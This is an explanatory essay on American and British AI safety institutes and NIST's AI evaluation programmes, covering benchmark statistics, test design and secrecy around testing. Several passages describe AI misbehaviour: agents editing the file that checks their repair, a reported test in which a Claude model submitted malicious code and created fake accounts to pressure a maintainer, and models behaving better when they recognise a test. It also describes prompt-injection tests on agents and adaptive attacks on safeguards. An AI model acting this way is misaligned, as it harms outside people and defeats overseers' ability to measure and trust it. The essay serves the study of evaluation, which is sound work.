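The Biden administration set up the American body as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would stay within NIST and work with the AI programmes in its Information Technology Laboratory, according to Burkhardt (2025) in *NIST Announcements*.

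The second change followed a September 2026 executive order. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". By September 30, NIST had retitled its general AI web page *Super intelligence*. The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It probably took that name between the September order and October 28, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called it "recently renamed".

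NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the American institute's mandate. The institute is industry's main government contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden backdoors. Because it must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, the same office tests American companies' products and defends their interests abroad.

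According to a March 2026 briefing (NIST, 2026), the institute runs automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. It also chairs a task force on national security tests, which includes the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the energy and homeland security departments. The institute tests agents too, which are models that can use software and act on a person's behalf. For these tests it built an imitation of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. An attacker can hide instructions in such a file, and the testers check whether the agent obeys them.

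The agreements give the institute access to models before and after release. Developers waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break the models' safeguards, and the two sides share results confidentially. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the institute since the Biden administration. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to provide unreleased models, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). *US to evaluate upcoming models* notes that the administration did not disclose the details of those agreements.

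The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute depends on developers' cooperation. Its staff test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, whether users can get around the safeguards, and whether models might escape human control.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The American institute's last director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. The two institutes have an agreement with each other and belong to an international network of ten government members. In February, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes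 Consensus Areas* (2026) announced the network's first list of shared practices for automated tests.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

The best-documented inheritance from the speech tests is in another part of NIST. In July 2026 the agency's Technology Test and Evaluation Division published a road map for the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme in which NIST acts as a neutral host (NIST, 2026). An organisation can submit unpublished data and a task. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them all on the same data with the same scoring rule. It then publishes a leaderboard listing each model's name, score and the uncertainty in that score.

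The new programme uses the common task method of NIST's speech tests, with tighter control. Speech contractors processed the secret recordings on their own computers, but the new programme keeps the test data in a closed environment. Companies also have some reason to trust NIST with their models, since it has promised to protect models and data as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not classified.

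NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests.

| Subject | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

The genome test is large enough to tell similar models apart. At an error rate of 10 percent, 10,000 independent trials give a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with about two points in the 1987 speech test.

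The last score in the table has a long history at NIST, whose tests of speaker recognition have used a detection cost function since the 1990s. In its usual form, the score is

$$C = c_M\,p\,P_M + c_F\,(1-p)\,P_F$$

where $p$ is the share of cases in which the event occurs, $P_M$ is the rate at which the system misses it, $P_F$ is the rate of false alarms, and $c_M$ and $c_F$ are the costs of the two errors. A lower score is better.

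The penalties assigned to errors can decide which system wins. Suppose 1 percent of images show an emergency and a false alarm carries a penalty of 1. System A misses 10 percent of emergencies and raises false alarms on 5 percent of the other images. System B misses 30 percent and raises false alarms on 1 percent. If the penalty for a miss is 50, the average penalty per image is 0.10 for A and 0.16 for B, so A wins. If it is 10, the averages are 0.06 for A and 0.04 for B, so B wins. The autonomy scales had the same problem with weights. A tester who publishes the penalties in advance cannot adjust them later to favour one developer.

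Mark Przybocki is also a loose link between NIST's current AI work and its earlier speech tests. In March 2026 he headed the Information Access Division in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and introduced the laboratory's AI work to the agency's advisers. In 1997 he and others who worked on NIST's speech tests published a paper on plotting missed detections against false alarms. This link does not show that he or other speech testers designed AITE.

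AITE is separate from the safety institute, and NIST's March briefing presents the institute and the laboratory as different programmes with different leaders. AITE's first tasks concern useful scientific and public safety work, while the institute concentrates on dangerous capabilities. The two sides also cooperate, and jointly wrote one of the year's main documents on statistics.

So far AITE is a plan with a small working example. It opened with three tests and results from a single model, so its leaderboard could not yet rank anything. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, because there are still so few tests. That warning would also have helped sponsors of the early speech systems.

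### Two meanings of an accuracy score

The joint document on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, came out in February 2026. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes two things a percentage score could mean. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the larger set of similar questions from which the test could have been drawn.

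The second is harder to estimate because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Suppose a model answers each of $n$ questions $k$ times. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of its success rate from one question to another, and $\sigma^2$ the average variance between its attempts at the same question. The standard errors are then

$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{nk}} \qquad SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{nk}}$$

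If a model averages 80 percent on 200 questions with five attempts at each, and $\tau^2$ is 0.09 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.07, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 2.3 for generalized accuracy. More attempts would reduce the first towards zero, but only more questions could bring the second below 2.1.

This affects rankings. If a second model with the same variances scores 84 percent, the gap is more than three standard errors for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy it is only slightly more than one, if the questions that are hard for one model are unrelated to those that are hard for the other. Among 22 leading models, NIST found pairs that may differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider set of questions. Generalized accuracy is the relevant comparison for a buyer who wants a model for new questions.

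To get more from the same data, the document recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version, the chance $p_{ij}$ that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - d_j$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $d_j$ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. If ability is higher by 2, it is 88 percent. The method requires more assumptions than a simple average, and the estimated ability is only as broad as the questions. But it can also expose odd questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' labels had only a weak relationship with what the models found difficult. The labels may be wrong, or people and models may struggle with different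 things.

In another example, the models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether logical arguments were valid, but the average doesn't show how their errors differed. They did much better on some penguin questions than on others, but were fairly consistent on each one. On the logical arguments, they were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would therefore help more with the arguments.

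Carroll and the Army's statisticians had also separated the sources of variation in their scores. NIST describes mixed models as established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators. The models come from statistics, and AI evaluators did not necessarily take them from the translation or vehicle tests.

NIST's January 2026 draft, NIST AI 800-2, covers the whole process of running an automated benchmark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes this process in three stages. An evaluator defines the objective and selects benchmarks to suit it, runs the tests, then analyses and reports the results. Starting with the objective helps prevent an evaluator from picking a familiar benchmark and deciding afterwards what it measured.

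Pallett's 1987 test procedures were more detailed because they covered only one task. The new draft is meant for anyone evaluating a language model, so it cannot go into such detail for every benchmark. Its advice is also voluntary, whereas contractors had to follow Pallett's rules if they wanted DARPA's money. The announcement describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge", which is fair for language models but not for AI testing in general.

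### Validity and cheating

In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, the institute's researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman list open questions about testing, as Evans and Messina did at the first PerMIS workshop in 2000. The paper's questions include how well a test in one field predicts results in another, how to detect overlap between training and test material, and what human baseline a model's score should be compared with.

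Keller and colleagues' example of poor construct validity is a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on accuracy at answering maths problems. A model might answer correctly because it saw similar problems in training or recognises the type of problem, yet be unable to work through an unfamiliar one. A tester could check by changing the numbers or wording and comparing the scores. They also ask how to distinguish best-case or worst-case performance from average reliability.

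The institute's list is more useful than the PerMIS white paper in one respect, because its questions concern particular claims and the evidence for them and do not require a definition of intelligence. But the questions are still unanswered, and some have been open for a quarter of a century. The list probably resembles the white paper more because of the nature of the problem than because anyone at the institute read the PerMIS proceedings.

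Cheating has changed more. In the 1987 speech test, contractors chose beforehand to use grammars that matched the list of sentences. An AI agent can find a shortcut by itself during the test; one asked to repair a program, for instance, might edit the file that checks the repair. In December 2025 the institute published research on how agents cheat, and NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes its method of using AI tools to search transcripts of agents' actions.

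A search like this needs human checking. If an agent cheats in 40 of 2,000 runs, a tool that catches 90 percent of the cheating and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest runs will flag 134 transcripts, of which only 36 contain cheating. The tool still saves a great deal of reading, but a tester who removed every flagged run would discard 98 honest results. Keller and colleagues list the use of AI to evaluate AI among the methods whose limits are not yet clear.

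### A decathlon with no fixed events

In August 2026, NIST published a draft called *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. The name recalls the Cognitive Decathlon, DARPA's unused set of tests for a machine with a toddler's abilities. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft introduces a four-stage method for designing an assessment. An organisation starts from its own objectives and assembles "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what it wants to measure.

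A hospital considering software that summarises patients' notes might test the accuracy of the summaries, then have doctors use them during a simulated shift. A bank would build a different assessment. Like Mueller's decathlon, these assessments use several tests because one task reveals too little. But the decathlon would have given every machine the same tests, so all the machines could have been compared in one table, which separate assessments don't allow.

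In practice the TEVV-Athlon has more in common with ALFUS, the autonomy framework that let each programme choose its own metrics and weights. This freedom makes a test more relevant to the organisation running it, but makes the results harder to compare between organisations. A developer designing its own assessment could also leave out the events it expected to fail. There is no sign that the framework descends from either of the earlier ones, and its name could have come directly from multi-event sports. The public comment period on the draft closed in October, and NIST may still change it.

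### Tests in which a high score is bad news

The older programmes rewarded ability, so a contractor with a better speech recogniser was more likely to keep its funding. But when a safety institute tests whether a model can help make a chemical weapon, a high score is a warning, and the developer may benefit from a low one.

In NIST's stair test, the manufacturer supplies an expert operator because it wants its robot to do as well as possible. An AI developer has less reason to bring out the best in its model when the test is of dangerous abilities. The institute's own staff therefore have to try hard enough to bring those abilities out, which is why they need permission to break the model's safeguards. If the model fails, they still have to consider whether it lacks the ability or they asked in the wrong way.

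DualChem, released in October 2026, is the first benchmark from the institute's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data. It has 600 questions about chemistry that can be used for good or harm. Scale kept the questions private and tested about 30 models on them. FedScoop reports that the models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67 percent. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it still answered in most cases.

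Scale's researchers were interested in "uplift", the help that a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows. One way to measure it is to give the same job to people with and without the model and subtract the averages:

$$U = \bar{S}_{\text{with}} - \bar{S}_{\text{without}}$$

RADAR's testers made the same kind of comparison in 2006. A model's accuracy on 600 questions is less direct evidence of uplift, because a novice might have found the answer in a textbook, or might have the right answer and still fail in the laboratory. Keller and colleagues list AI's effect on people's ability to do realistic laboratory work as an open problem.

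Security tests also differ from tests on fixed data because an attacker can adapt. The institute has built a system that generates attacks on a model, keeps and alters the most successful ones, and tries again. Its score reflects how much of this effort a successful attack needs. The institute reports that ordinary security benchmarks often overstate models' robustness against adaptive attackers. An average over a fixed list of attacks provides little assurance if an attacker can keep searching for one that works.

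The tests can affect outsiders. DARPA's race officials could stop any vehicle by radio. But during a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in October that no harm had resulted. Testers who connect an agent to the internet need an equivalent of that emergency stop that works before the agent's actions reach anyone else.

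### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the robots in DARPA's LAGR programme, a language model can sometimes recognise a test from its wording or artificial setting, and may behave differently as a result. When the UK institute replayed the July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested.

The fall in attacks is therefore hard to interpret. Let $r$ be the rate of bad behaviour when a model thinks the situation is real, $s$ the rate when it thinks it is in a test, and $q$ the share of test runs in which it recognises the test. The tester observes

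$$b = (1-q)\,r + q\,s$$

If $r$ is 10 percent, $s$ is 1 percent and the model recognises no tests, the tester sees bad behaviour in 10 percent of runs. If the model recognises 80 percent of the tests, that figure falls to 2.8 percent, although the model would behave no better in real use. The model's written comments about being tested are an imperfect guide to $q$, because it may notice a test without mentioning it or suspect one without acting differently.

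Sequestered data does not solve this problem, because a new test can still look like a test. Testers can make the setting more realistic, as the institute did with its imitation office, but that sometimes means connecting the test to the real world, which carries the risks that the British test exposed.

New tests also become too easy sooner. DARPA's Resource Management task lasted about five years. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." An institute with $10 million a year will struggle to replace tests that quickly, which is one reason to share the work with companies like Scale.

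### Testing by permission

DARPA could make a test a condition of funding. The institutes do not fund the leading models, and their access depends on agreements that developers enter voluntarily, so a company that dislikes a test can, in principle, decline the next one.

AI safety institutes run their own tests, but when the government keeps the results confidential, the public still has to take developers' word for a great deal. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* overstates this dependence when it argues that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by AI companies or by vendors those companies select.

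Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download and run them, so the institute can test them without the developer's permission. It has assessed several from China, and the administration told it in the 2025 AI Action Plan to publish such assessments where appropriate. The American public may therefore learn more from its government about some Chinese models than about the most capable American ones.

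### Results kept from the public

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026) summarises the report, which linked the pause to the implementation of a new executive order. The institute was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

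Later evidence mostly supports this. The Associated Press reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. But the institute's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on June 16, a week after the Journal's report, so the halt was not complete. The pause may have exempted Chinese models or taken effect gradually. The Associated Press also reported, citing two former officials, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the institute more influence and money.

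The executive order, signed on June 2 according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, created a separate voluntary testing framework under which companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classifies both the process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and the threshold for which models the framework covers. The order did not classify the framework itself, and observers had expected to see it.

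On August 4, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for testing AI models and would share the details only with companies that might take part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on September 10. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. These reports from several established outlets are consistent, so the framework's secrecy is better established than the exact terms of the institute's pause.

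Officials have a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help an attacker, and published questions could end up in the next model's training data. Earlier testers also kept material secret, including Pallett's recordings and DARPA's weights for the 2005 qualifying event.

Anyone could read Pallett's test procedures, or NIST's stair test, and see how the testers reached the scores. But if a test's method, threshold and results are all secret, outsiders can't tell whether it measures hacking ability or something easier, or whether officials lowered the standard for a favoured company. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish the scoring rule, the number of trials and the uncertainty, as NIST plans to do in its technology evaluation.

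### An old craft or a new task

Keller and colleagues place their work in NIST's "long tradition" of measurement science, yet they also call AI measurement science "an emerging field". Both descriptions are partly true. Much of the institutes' work with benchmarks redevelops older methods. Carroll, Pallett and the Army's statisticians had already dealt with sampling, blind data, baselines and repeated runs, and their methods still apply to language models. Reporting a single percentage without an error bar in 2026 is a mistake that government testers knew how to avoid sixty years earlier.

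The old reports don't cover everything the institutes need. Earlier testers never had to ask whether a machine was behaving well because it had recognised the test, and their methods give little help with that. They also rarely had to search for abilities that a developer might prefer them not to find. Some of the older methods still apply to these newer problems, however. For example, RADAR's comparison of people with and without an assistant is a sound basis for an uplift study, provided that the testers can choose a safe substitute for the dangerous task.

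The largest difference is the tester's authority. DARPA could require contractors to take a test it had designed and stop funding those that failed. The American institute can carefully measure a dangerous ability and still lack the power to delay a release or, at present, the freedom to publish its findings.
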